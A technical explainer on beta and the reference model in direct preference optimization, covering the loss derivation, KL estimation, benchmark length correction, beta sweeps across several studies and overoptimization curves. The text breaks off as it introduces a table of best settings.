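# Beta and the reference model in direct preference optimization

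## DPO, its reference model and what beta is meant to do

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses: a chosen response, which a human or an AI judge preferred, and a rejected one. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers now use it widely to turn raw language models into assistants.

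Besides the data, DPO requires a reference model and a positive number β (beta). The loss compares the reference model's probabilities with those of the model in training, and β multiplies the comparison. The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the model that training starts from, which is usually an SFT model, meaning a pre-trained model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model for their dialogue experiment, so they made one by fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone. The model in training is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a probability distribution over actions, which here are responses.

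### From a KL penalty to a loss on pairs

β comes from RLHF. There, developers first fit a reward model to human comparisons, so that it assigns a score r(x, y) to a response y to a prompt x. Then they train the policy to earn high scores without straying far from the reference model. The quantity they maximize is

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref )

where π_θ is the policy with its trainable weights θ, π_ref is the reference model, and E is an average over prompts from the dataset and responses that the policy itself writes. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another; it is zero when they are identical. β is the price of one unit of divergence, in units of reward.

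The penalty is meant to limit overoptimization, in which response quality falls as training moves the policy further from the reference model. A reward model is reliable only on text resembling its training data, so a policy that produces other kinds of text can get high scores for bad answers. The penalty is also meant to keep the answers varied.

The objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best possible policy is

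π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over every response the model could write, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. There are too many possible responses to compute this sum in practice.

DPO gets round Z(x) by turning the formula inside out. Solved for the reward, it reads r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x). Now bring in the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of comparisons, which sets the probability that a judge prefers y_w to y_l at σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ). The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference in reward counts, both responses answer the same prompt, and so Z(x) cancels. What remains is to put the trainable policy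 in the place of π* and look for the weights that make the recorded preferences most probable. For one pair, this gives the DPO loss:

L = −log σ( βΔ )

Δ = [ log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x) ] − [ log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x) ]

Here y_w is the chosen response, y_l is the rejected one, and the logarithms are natural. The margin Δ is the policy's log-probability gap between the two responses minus the reference model's gap. For a single response, β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) is called the implicit reward because it replaces the reward in the derivation. βΔ is therefore the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. Training needs neither a separate reward model nor any sampling from the policy.

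### A pair in numbers

Take a prompt for which the reference model prefers the wrong answer, and suppose some training has already happened. With β = 0.1:

| Response | Reference probability | Policy probability | Log ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Rejected | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.693 | −0.069 |

The margin is 0.405 − (−0.693) = 1.099. Multiplying it by β = 0.1 gives 0.110, σ(0.110) is 0.527, and the loss is −log 0.527 = 0.640. With β = 1, the same probabilities would give a loss of 0.288. Before the first training step, the policy and the reference model were identical, so the margin was 0 and the loss was log 2, or 0.693. Every run that starts this way has the same initial loss, whatever the value of β.

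The margin measures how far the policy has moved relative to the reference model, not whether it ranks the two responses correctly. If the policy had reached only 0.12 for the chosen response and 0.15 for the rejected one, the margin would be 0.47, but the rejected response would still be more likely. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, identify this mismatch as one consequence of including the reference model in the reward.

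Real responses have far smaller probabilities than these. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Software adds log-probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities, and margins of tens or hundreds are not unusual.

### The standard reading of beta

On the standard reading, a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model in DPO, as it did in the objective above. Liu, Liu and Cohan describe β as the strength of the KL regularization, and their results table lists the SFT model before DPO training under β = ∞.

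By the formula for π*, the margin at the optimum, which is the chosen response's log ratio of π* to π_ref minus the rejected one's, equals the reward gap divided by β. If the gap is 1, judges prefer the chosen response 73% of the time under Bradley–Terry. At β = 0.1 the margin has to be 10, so the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one must be about 22,000 times the reference model's odds. At β = 0.01 the margin has to be 100, a factor of roughly 10^43. Small shifts per token can produce this factor because they add up over a long response. If both responses run to 200 tokens, an average shift of 0.25 in the log-probability of each token, up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one, is enough.

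These figures assume that the data record how often judges prefer each response and that training reaches the optimum. Many preference datasets hold only one verdict per pair. For one such pair taken alone, the loss −log σ(βΔ) keeps falling as the margin grows, more and more slowly, without reaching a minimum. The margin at the end of a real run must then depend partly on when training stops.

Equating β with the penalty weight also relies on a convention about the noise in the judges' verdicts. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) writes the penalty weight as λ and the scale of this noise as s. The coefficient in the DPO loss is then λ/s, and the usual derivation sets s to 1. A heavier penalty and more decisive judges both raise λ/s, so comparisons alone cannot distinguish them.

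### Measuring how far the policy moved

Testing the standard reading requires distinguishing the nominal KL strength from the realized KL. The nominal KL strength is the penalty weight that β represents in the derivation. The realized KL is the divergence between the trained policy and a stated reference, measured after training.

KL divergence has a direction, and the two directions can give quite different answers:

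- Reverse KL, KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), averages log( π_θ / π_ref ) over responses that the policy writes. This is the penalty in the RLHF objective.
- Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), averages log( π_ref / π_θ ) over responses that the reference model writes.

Suppose the reference model gives two answers with probability 0.5 each and training moves the policy to 0.99 and 0.01. The reverse KL is 0.64 and the forward KL is 1.61. If the policy drops the second answer, the reverse KL rises only to 0.69, whereas the forward KL grows without limit. Reverse KL responds mainly to text that the policy generates often and the reference model rarely would, while forward KL responds to text that the policy has stopped generating. The names vary between papers. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) uses "reverse" for the divergence of the trained policy from the reference, as here, but Kruzhilov calls the same quantity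 "forward".

Computing the KL divergence exactly would require a sum over all possible responses, so researchers estimate it from samples. For reverse KL, they sample the policy's answers to a set of prompts, score each answer under both models, and average the log ratios. Kruzhilov did this with 256 validation prompts and eight answers to each. For forward KL, the answers have to come from the reference model instead. The plain average is unbiased but noisy, so an estimate can be negative even though the true KL divergence never is. One of Kruzhilov's runs, still very close to its reference model after an epoch, had an estimate of −0.0033 per token.

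A steadier method calculates the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled answer, using the probabilities that both models already assign to every token in the vocabulary. Adding these values along the answer gives an estimate that is still unbiased, is never negative and has at most the variance of the plain average. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, tried both methods on GPT-2, a small model that they had trained with DPO to write positive film reviews. Both gave a reverse KL of 6.76 per response. With one sample per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for the plain average and 0.11 for the steadier method. A popular third estimator, which John Schulman proposed in 2020, also avoids negative values, but in its usual form it gave 6.28 with a standard deviation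 of 2.54. A few sampled reviews that had been far more probable before training distorted its estimate.

A KL estimate depends on where the text came from as well as on the formula. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the function estimates a KL divergence only on tokens sampled from the right distribution, and on any other text the result estimates neither the forward nor the reverse KL. DPO's loss uses log ratios on the chosen and rejected responses in a fixed dataset, and often neither the current policy nor the reference model generated those responses. Averaging the log ratios therefore does not give the realized KL.

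KL divergence can be reported per response or per token. A per-response figure sums the divergence over all tokens of an answer, as Rafailov and colleagues did, and a per-token figure divides that sum by the answer's length. A divergence of 0.1 per token amounts to 10 for an answer of 100 tokens and 50 for an answer of 500, so the 6.76 from the film reviews cannot be compared with a per-token result without knowing how long the reviews were. Training may also change the length of the policy's answers. If they double in length at the same per-token divergence, the per-response KL doubles.

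### AlpacaEval 2 and the length correction

Many DPO experiments use AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test with 805 instructions, to measure whether the answers got better, because distance from the reference model doesn't show this. The tested model answers each instruction, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo compares that answer with a baseline answer that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. The win rate is GPT-4 Turbo's average probability of preferring the tested model's answer, so a model that matches the baseline scores 50%.

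The judge favors long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) prompted the baseline model either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, and its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from which model wrote the answer, the difference in length from the baseline's answer, and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length difference to zero and average the predictions to get the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how the model would have scored with answers as long as the baseline's. With this correction, the baseline model's win rate under the same prompts ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%.

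The corrected ranking also matches human preferences more closely. Its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This is good evidence that the test can rank quite different models, but weaker evidence that it can separate two versions of one model that were trained with neighbouring values of β and score a point apart. Scores from different judges are also hard to compare, and some experiments replace GPT-4 Turbo with a cheaper judge. Kruzhilov, for example, used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba.

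### What the loss leaves out

For each training pair, the DPO loss takes four log-probabilities and β. It draws no responses from the policy, so it never computes the KL divergence that β is meant to weight. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the KL constraint as "implicitly integrated" through the reference model. Kruzhilov stresses that DPO has no explicit KL term. β also scales the gradient, which further complicates the standard interpretation. The margin between two responses also doesn't determine the probabilities of all the others. If a policy trained with DPO nevertheless stays close to its reference model, it is unclear whether the cause is β, the choice of reference model, or just a low learning rate and early stopping.

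## Testing beta from 0.1 to 0.005 on Mistral 7B and Tulu 2

In their paper on reference policies, Liu and colleagues tested the effect of β by training the same model with five values, from 0.1 down to 0.005, and changing nothing else.

Liu and colleagues took their data from UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 instructions. Each instruction has four answers from different language models, and GPT-4 scored every answer. The chosen response is the answer with the highest score, and the rejected one is picked at random from the other three. The team started from two SFT models with about seven billion parameters each: a version of Mistral 7B, and Tulu 2 7B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 2. The reference model in each case was a frozen copy of the SFT model.

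Every run made three passes over the data in batches of 32 pairs, or roughly 6,000 updates. Liu and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 500 updates and kept the one with the lowest DPO loss on held-out pairs. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent:

| β | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
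| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate |

Both models performed best with β well below 0.1, the value used in the published recipes for their model families, but got worse quickly when β was too small. At 0.01, Tulu 2 scored lower than it had before DPO. At 0.005, its output broke down and it has no score.

The exact position of each peak is less certain. If all 805 of the benchmark's verdicts were plain wins or losses, the standard error would be about 1.3 points for a score near 16% and about 1.1 points for a score near 10%. With errors that large, Mistral's scores at 0.02 and 0.01 are indistinguishable, and its dip at 0.05 may be noise. Tulu 2 gained only about one point between 0.1 and its peak. The deterioration at the smallest values of beta is much less likely to be due to chance.

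### Why the reward can be right when the policy is wrong

Liu and colleagues also checked how often the trained models ranked held-out pairs correctly. The implicit reward ranks a pair correctly when the margin Δ is positive, and the policy does so when it gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one.

| β | Implicit reward, Mistral | Implicit reward, Tulu 2 | Policy, Mistral | Policy, Tulu 2 |
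|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 50.0% | 50.0% | 43.5% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 77.3% | 49.5% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 74.4% | 77.8% | 51.3% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 76.6% | 54.4% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 75.8% | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 75.0% | 70.4% | 68.0% |

The implicit reward ranks the chosen response above the rejected one in about three-quarters of pairs at every tested value of β. The SFT models are assigned 50% on this measure by convention, because their margins are all zero. The policy's own probabilities favor the chosen response in fewer than half of the pairs before DPO training, and still do at β = 0.1. Length probably contributes to the low starting accuracy. Each additional token lowers a response's probability, so a chosen response is at a disadvantage when it is longer than the rejected one.

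The two results fit together because the policy's log-probability gap is the reference model's gap plus the margin. Suppose the SFT model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −240 and the rejected one −200. Its gap is −40. Now train until βΔ reaches 1:

| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference gap | −40 | −40 |
| Margin Δ | 10 | 100 |
| Loss | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| Policy gap | −30 | 60 |

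Both columns have the same loss, and the implicit reward ranks the responses correctly in both, but the chosen response becomes the more probable one only with β = 0.01. A margin of 10 reverses the order only for pairs whose reference gap was between −10 and 0. In the Mistral runs, the net gain over the SFT model was 6 pairs per 100 at β = 0.1 and 27 per 100 at β = 0.005.

However, more accurate ranking did not mean better answers. Mistral ranked pairs most accurately at a beta of 0.005, where its win rate had already dropped by almost four points. Tulu 2 ranked 68% of pairs correctly at the setting where it could no longer write properly. A ranking test compares only two existing responses, so a model can order them correctly while giving high probability to nonsense.

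### A few tokens change enormously

To find out what goes wrong at small β, Liu and colleagues compared the Mistral policies with their reference model token by token. For each token in the vocabulary, they averaged the change in its log-probability over the held-out UltraFeedback data. DPO generally lowered token probabilities, but most changed little while a small group changed enormously. This group grew as β decreased. For some tokens, the average change reached −10, which made them about 22,000 times less likely under the policy than under the reference model.

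Among tokens that occurred at least 100 times, the end-of-sequence token, which a model produces to finish its answer, had the largest drop in log-probability, and the drop was larger at smaller β. Suppose the SFT model would end an answer at a natural stopping point with probability 0.9. A drop of 2 in the log-probability reduces this to 0.12, so the answer will usually continue past that point. Liu and colleagues found longer outputs at smaller β. At β = 0.01, Mistral's answers were on average 75% longer than the SFT model's. The length-controlled score corrects for this imperfectly, so length may still account for some of the gain.

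Liu and colleagues conclude that a constraint on whole responses does little to prevent extreme changes in single tokens. The arithmetic supports this conclusion, because the DPO loss treats a log ratio of −10 for a 200-token response the same whether every token shifted by −0.05 or one token's probability fell almost to zero.

These token averages are also the closest the experiment comes to measuring how far the policy moved. A smaller β seems to have allowed more movement, as the standard reading predicts. But the averages are computed on text from a fixed dataset, so they are not the realized KL, which Liu and colleagues did not report. They use "KL constraint strength" throughout to mean the nominal strength set by β.

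### Training without the reference model

If the best β is so small, perhaps the reference model is unnecessary. Liu and colleagues tested this on Mistral by deleting it from the loss, which leaves

L = −log σ( β [ log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x) ] )

They show that this loss has a derivation parallel to DPO's. It starts from a different objective:

E[ r(x, y) ] + β · H( π_θ )

H is the entropy, the average of −log π_θ(y|x) over the policy's own responses. It is high when the policy spreads its probability widely. The best policy for this objective follows the earlier formula for π* with π_ref removed, and the same steps that gave the DPO loss then give the loss above. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the maximum-entropy setting.

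The entropy term rewards variety of any kind. Over a finite set of N responses, the entropy equals log N minus the policy's KL divergence from the uniform distribution. Removing the reference model therefore amounts to replacing it with one that assigns the same probability to every string of tokens, fluent or not.

Liu and colleagues tried a third version as well. It keeps a reference model but hides the prompt from it, so that the policy's probability for a response is compared only with how likely the SFT model finds that text in general. Each method appears here with its best β:

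| Training | Best β | Win rate (%) | Policy ranking accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | 7.57 | 43.5% | 205.0 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359.4 |
| No reference model | 100 | 12.84 | 69.7% | 744.5 |
| Reference model without the prompt | 0.01 | 13.63 | 60.2% | 389.3 |

The model trained without a reference model still beat the SFT model by a wide margin. It also ranked pairs better than DPO, but its answers were twice as long and it scored 3.4 points lower. The version with the hidden prompt kept lengths close to DPO's, which suggests that a general measure of how plausible text is can be enough to stop answers from getting too long. It still scored 2.6 points below DPO.

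The best β without a reference model was 10,000 times DPO's. Liu and colleagues think the extra entropy helps prevent degeneration. The shape of the loss may matter too. With β = 100, the loss on a pair is 0.693 when the two responses are equally likely and 0.00005 when the chosen one's log-probability is 0.1 higher. By then the pair has almost no influence on training, so further training on it does little to widen the gap.

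The probability of the end-of-sequence token differed more between chosen and rejected responses under DPO than under training without the reference model, which gave the token more extreme probabilities overall. This fits the view that the reference model stabilizes training, although the figures are averages over runs with different β.

The choice of β can affect which method looks better. ORPO, which needs no reference model and adds ordinary training on the chosen responses, scored 14.7 in a comparable setting. That is higher than the 13.42 of Zephyr, an earlier DPO model trained from the same Mistral starting point with β = 0.1, but lower than the 16.25 that Liu and colleagues reached with β = 0.01.

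### How far the result carries

Liu and colleagues repeated the sweep on Qwen2-1.5B, a smaller model from Alibaba. Its score peaked at β = 0.02, as Tulu 2's had, and the model degenerated at 0.001. But the scores were erratic, falling from 5.89 at 0.02 to 4.91 at 0.01 and then rising to 5.52 at 0.005. The SFT model scored 4.82. Differences this small are close to the benchmark's noise.

These scores come from AlpacaEval 2. GPT-4 models judged the answers and also scored the training data, so the experiment partly measures how well a policy learned GPT-4's preferences. Liu and colleagues ran no human evaluation, which they acknowledge as a limitation, and tested no model above about seven billion parameters. The best β also depends on the reference model, and it rose to 1.0 with a stronger and compatible one.

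A more serious gap is that they did not vary the learning rate together with β. A value of β that does badly at one learning rate may do well at another. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) describes a design that avoids this problem by testing at least six values of β per method, with several learning rates for each, and comparing the values of β at their best rates. *Pre-DPO* (2025) uses a smaller search that fixes the learning rate, tries seven values of β from 0.005 to 1.0, and then varies the rate only for the two best settings. This search can miss a β that does well only at a different rate.

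In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate and β on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They tested all five on a shared grid of three learning rates and three values of β (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04). For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart (Elo is a rating calculated from pairwise wins), while DPO's improvement over the SFT model was 176 points. The worst settings made the model worse than the SFT model.

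On Dolci, a newer preference dataset from the Allen Institute, β = 0.01 gave the best average over eleven benchmarks at every model size. On UltraFeedback, the dataset Liu and colleagues used, β = 0.04 was best for the four larger models, always with the highest learning rate. When Mahadik and colleagues applied the best Dolci setting to UltraFeedback at 8 and 14 billion parameters, it ranked last of the nine settings. Both of the best β values lie at the edge of the grid, and each setting had only one training run. The UltraFeedback runs had about 469 updates, while the earlier sweep had roughly 6,000. Both studies found that values below 0.1 can work well, but their best values differ even on the same data.

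Their results also cast some doubt on choosing checkpoints by validation loss. Among finished runs with the same β but different learning rates, the correlation between low loss and good benchmark results ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 depending on model size. They didn't compare checkpoints within a single run, but Liu and colleagues may still have stopped some runs at a poor point in training, and at a different point for each β.

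A smaller β also helped in online DPO, where the policy continually generates new pairs for a judge model to label. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies with β from 0.1 down to 0.002. As β fell, peak quality, as rated by a larger judge, rose from 357 to 1,122 Elo, though it dipped slightly between 0.02 and 0.01. The smoothed KL estimates at those peaks rose from 0.061 to 0.887. No run collapsed at small β, perhaps because the runs lasted only about 260 updates, or because new pairs expose bad outputs that a fixed dataset never contains.

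### Tasks where a larger beta worked better

Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*, found the opposite trend. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on addition and subtraction problems that it already solved every time. Both responses in each pair were correct, and the model itself judged which was better. With the learning rate and the number of epochs fixed, accuracy on harder problems rose from 5.06% at β = 0.1 to 8.75% at 0.5 and 13.56% at 5. The untrained model scored 10.63%, so training with the usual β of 0.1 roughly halved its accuracy.

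Hiss and colleagues blame unreliable pairs, which seems plausible. The model's rankings correlated only weakly with those of a stronger judge, at about 0.15 on average. If the preferences are mostly noise, following them closely makes the policy worse, so a setting that limits how closely it follows them helps. UltraFeedback's labels, by contrast, come from the same family of models that later judges the answers.

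*Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a milder case. As β rose from 0.1 to 0.5, with all other settings identical, accuracy increased from 86.6% to 88.6%. The disagreement rate, used there as a sign of overshooting, fell from 93.9% to 72.5%.

The largest gain comes from a small three-layer network rather than a language model. Sharifullin, Gorshkov and Clay (2026), in *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization*, trained the network to find the insurance rules that apply to a request for medical treatment. At each step it picks one of ten passages or stops. A rule-based program then decides the request from the passages collected. The reference model is a network that imitates logged searches, and DPO compares single steps from more and less successful searches.

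| β | Training epochs | Correct decisions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 79.5% | 11.4 |
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 85.5% | 11.2 |
| 3.0 | 2,000 | 92.0% | 10.6 |

Sharifullin and colleagues attribute the improvement to the KL constraint, because a higher β keeps the policy near a good reference model. But the number of epochs quadrupled while β rose sixfold, so the table doesn't show how much each change contributed. An imitation network of the same design also made 92.0% correct decisions, but it took 20 steps every time. Judged by step count, the policy with β = 3.0 was the furthest of the three from imitation. The derivation of DPO also doesn't quite apply here, because the two steps in a pair come from different situations, so the Z terms don't cancel.

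The size of β also means something different in such a task, because the margin compares two single choices among eleven options rather than two responses of several hundred tokens. A margin of 1 with β = 3 gives the same loss as a margin of 300 with β = 0.01, so tasks with short outputs can need a larger β without needing a tighter constraint. This could also be why *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) reports its best result at β = 0.2, on a task where each response is a label for whether two sentences mean the same thing. Short outputs cannot explain the arithmetic result, where the responses are full worked solutions.

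Researchers disagree about whether a higher β makes training more or less cautious. The paraphrase study attributes its slightly worse results above 0.2 to overly aggressive updates, and *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) treats a larger β as stronger pressure to fit the preferences. Both descriptions reverse the standard reading, but they have some basis, since β multiplies the gradient as well as the margin. Kruzhilov found that, at a fixed learning rate, the policy's distance from the reference model first grows and then shrinks as β rises, so two sweeps over different ranges could show opposite trends even on the same task.

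## Measuring KL divergence as beta varies: summarization and dialogue experiments

Most of these sweeps recorded how well the trained policy performed but not how far it had moved from its reference model. Rafailov and colleagues measured both in the original DPO paper, on a task whose reward they could compute exactly. The policy was GPT-2-large, fine-tuned on IMDb film reviews, and it had to continue the opening of a review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier scored the continuations and had also picked the chosen response in each training pair.

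"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" compares DPO, trained with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, mainly with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, run with KL targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12. It measures the average reward and the reverse KL per response on test prompts every 100 training steps. Plotting reward against KL gives a frontier, the highest reward each method achieved at a given KL.

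DPO's frontier was above PPO's throughout, and even above that of a PPO version trained on the classifier's own scores. Rafailov and colleagues concluded that DPO trades off reward against KL more efficiently, although both methods are meant to optimize the same objective.

This is good evidence about the two methods but weaker evidence about β. Each run contributed checkpoints from many stages of training, so a point with low KL could come from a large β or from an early checkpoint. One classifier also both labelled the pairs and scored the results, so the preferences rewarded exactly what the test measured, whereas overoptimization usually arises when the two differ.

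For summarization and dialogue, which have no exact reward, the researchers used GPT-4 to judge the outputs and barely tuned β. The win rate in dialogue fell slightly during training, and they did not determine whether this was overoptimization.

### Win rates rise and then fall

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) examined that question in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models from Pythia, a family of open research models, to summarize Reddit posts, using about 92,000 preference pairs from the TL;DR dataset. The models had 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and each size was trained with seven values of β for one epoch at a learning rate of 5 × 10^−7. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the trained models' summaries with those in the dataset on 256 held-out posts.

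The KL divergence from the reference model at the end of training was clearly higher when β was smaller. The win rate rose with KL up to a point, then fell.

The decline often began early. In runs with a small β, the win rate peaked after about a quarter of the epoch, then fell while the KL kept growing. With batches of 128 pairs, a quarter of the epoch is about 180 updates, and the learning rate was warming up for the first 150. The exact timing is uncertain because the team evaluated only four intermediate checkpoints per run, and a win rate near 50% on 256 posts has a standard error of about three points. But the same rise and fall appeared at several model sizes, and again when the team trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues.

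Under the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference model than the larger models did, scored poorly and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The same β can therefore produce different KLs at different model sizes, even with the same data and learning rate.

Rafailov and colleagues ran the same experiment with two related losses. Written with DPO's margin Δ, they are:

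- IPO: (βΔ − 1)²
- SLiC: max(0, 1 − βΔ)

SLiC's loss gives no incentive to widen the margin on a pair once βΔ reaches 1. IPO's loss also penalizes margins that overshoot its target, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows. SLiC nevertheless performed much like DPO. IPO ended with a lower KL at the same β, and its largest model showed little or no overoptimization. So removing the incentive to widen the margin past a fixed point may not be enough to limit overoptimization, although β isn't exactly comparable across the three losses.

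### The shape of the curve

To describe the hump, Rafailov and colleagues borrowed a formula from research on RLHF. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second, less accurate reward model on its labels, optimized against that second model, and tracked what happened to the gold score. The formula is

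R(d) = d · (a − b log d), with d = √KL

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. (Both papers write b as β, but it is unrelated to the β in the DPO loss.) Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d* = exp(a/b − 1). With t = d/d*, the height of the curve relative to its peak is

R(d) / R(d*) = t · (1 − log t)

R reaches 85% of its maximum at a quarter of the peak's KL (t = 0.5) and falls to 61% at four times the peak's KL (t = 2). A policy can therefore have a KL well below the peak's and lose little of R.

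For DPO, win rates replaced the gold score. The formula fitted them with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL fitted them about as well as the formula did. The data therefore suggest that win rate rises and then falls as KL grows, but they don't clearly favor this formula over the quadratic in √KL.

The hump also remained when the team replaced the reverse KL with an estimate of the forward KL, the average fall in the log-probability of held-out chosen responses. This average approximates the forward KL if the reference model writes text like those responses, which supervised fine-tuning on chosen responses is meant to ensure. Win rates at first improved as the estimate grew, so a falling probability for the chosen responses does not by itself mean that training has gone wrong.

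Common training statistics, the DPO loss and the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking pairs, were only weakly related to the win rate, so they were of little help in finding the peak. Liu and colleagues and Mahadik and colleagues found similar results in their sweeps.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit and generates no text during training, so it is less obvious why it should overoptimize.

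Rafailov and colleagues' explanation starts from the implicit reward, which scores every possible response because the policy assigns each one a probability. Each training pair constrains only the difference between two log ratios, so 92,000 pairs leave nearly the whole distribution undetermined. Many policies can have the same loss but assign very different probabilities to text that nobody compared. In RLHF the policy learns from the errors of a separate reward model, whereas in DPO the same network is both the policy and the unreliable reward.

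To observe this, the team built a small tree in which they could calculate the probability of every path. A network picked one of three actions at each branching point, much as a language model picks its next token. The network first imitated three example paths, then learned from one preference between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to paths outside the data, and the probability of the paths in the preference pair could fall at the same time.

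The team chose an extreme case, a single preference, to exaggerate the effect. DPO's results also varied a good deal between repetitions, as one would expect from a loss with many equally good solutions.

β affects how much damage an error in the reward can do. Suppose the reference model gives an odd continuation a probability of 0.01, and the reward wrongly rates it 1 point above the only alternative. By the formula for π*, the best policy for that reward gives the odd continuation a probability of 2.7% at β = 1 and 99.6% at β = 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues make a related argument about single tokens. When β is small, the estimated value of a half-written answer depends almost entirely on its best-looking continuation, including continuations that never occurred in the data. This could explain why small values overoptimize sooner, but the tree experiment doesn't confirm it, since similar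 trends appeared at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

### Longer answers at small beta

Length is the clearest case of DPO producing responses unlike those in its training data. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B on the TL;DR and HH datasets with β at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. In both datasets, the chosen responses are only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 versus 75.7 tokens for HH and 37.9 versus 35.2 for TL;DR. The trained policies wrote much longer answers than either, and the answers grew as β fell.

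The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46% of its variance on answers that the policies generated. This is the pattern to expect from the argument about undetermined rewards, with a score that looks sound on the training pairs but is skewed elsewhere.

Park and colleagues then added a length penalty. They subtracted α|y| from the reward in the RLHF objective, where |y| is the number of tokens in the response and α sets the strength of the penalty. Repeating DPO's derivation gives

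L = −log σ( βΔ + α(|y_w| − |y_l|) )

If the chosen response is longer, the new term is positive, so the loss starts lower and the pair has less influence on training than it would if the chosen response were shorter.

With this penalty, runs at low β, including 0.05, produced answers about as long as those from runs at β = 0.5. Their KL was significantly higher, and their win rates were higher by close to 20% on HH and 15% on TL;DR. Across all runs, KL and length were only weakly correlated. The extra divergence at low β had evidently improved the answers as well as padded them, and a larger β had suppressed both effects.

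In a longer, two-epoch run on HH with β = 0.1, standard DPO began padding its answers early. Within the first tenth of an epoch, they were almost twice as long as the SFT model's. Its win rate peaked at that point, while answer length and KL kept rising for the rest of the run. The run with the length penalty improved steadily and finished with a higher win rate than standard DPO, at less than 40% of the KL and little more than half the length.

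Park and colleagues suspect that the early peak comes from GPT-4's preference for long answers, with standard DPO getting the easy gain from length at once and then failing to learn subtler qualities. That can't fully explain the peak, because when Rafailov and colleagues applied the same penalty to summarization with the 2.8-billion-parameter model, overoptimization remained and may have worsened.

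### Tuning the learning rate for each beta

The TL;DR curves and the win rates that Liu and colleagues obtained on UltraFeedback each come from a single learning rate. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* varies the learning rate as well as β. Its main DPO experiments covered β = 0.001, 0.003, 0.005, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The general design had four learning rates for each β, from 3 × 10^−7 to 10^−6, but the team left out the lowest for DPO on Llama models because results had already worsened steadily as the rate fell. Separate experiments on mathematics used a similar range of β, extended to 0.2.

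These were the best settings for DPO:

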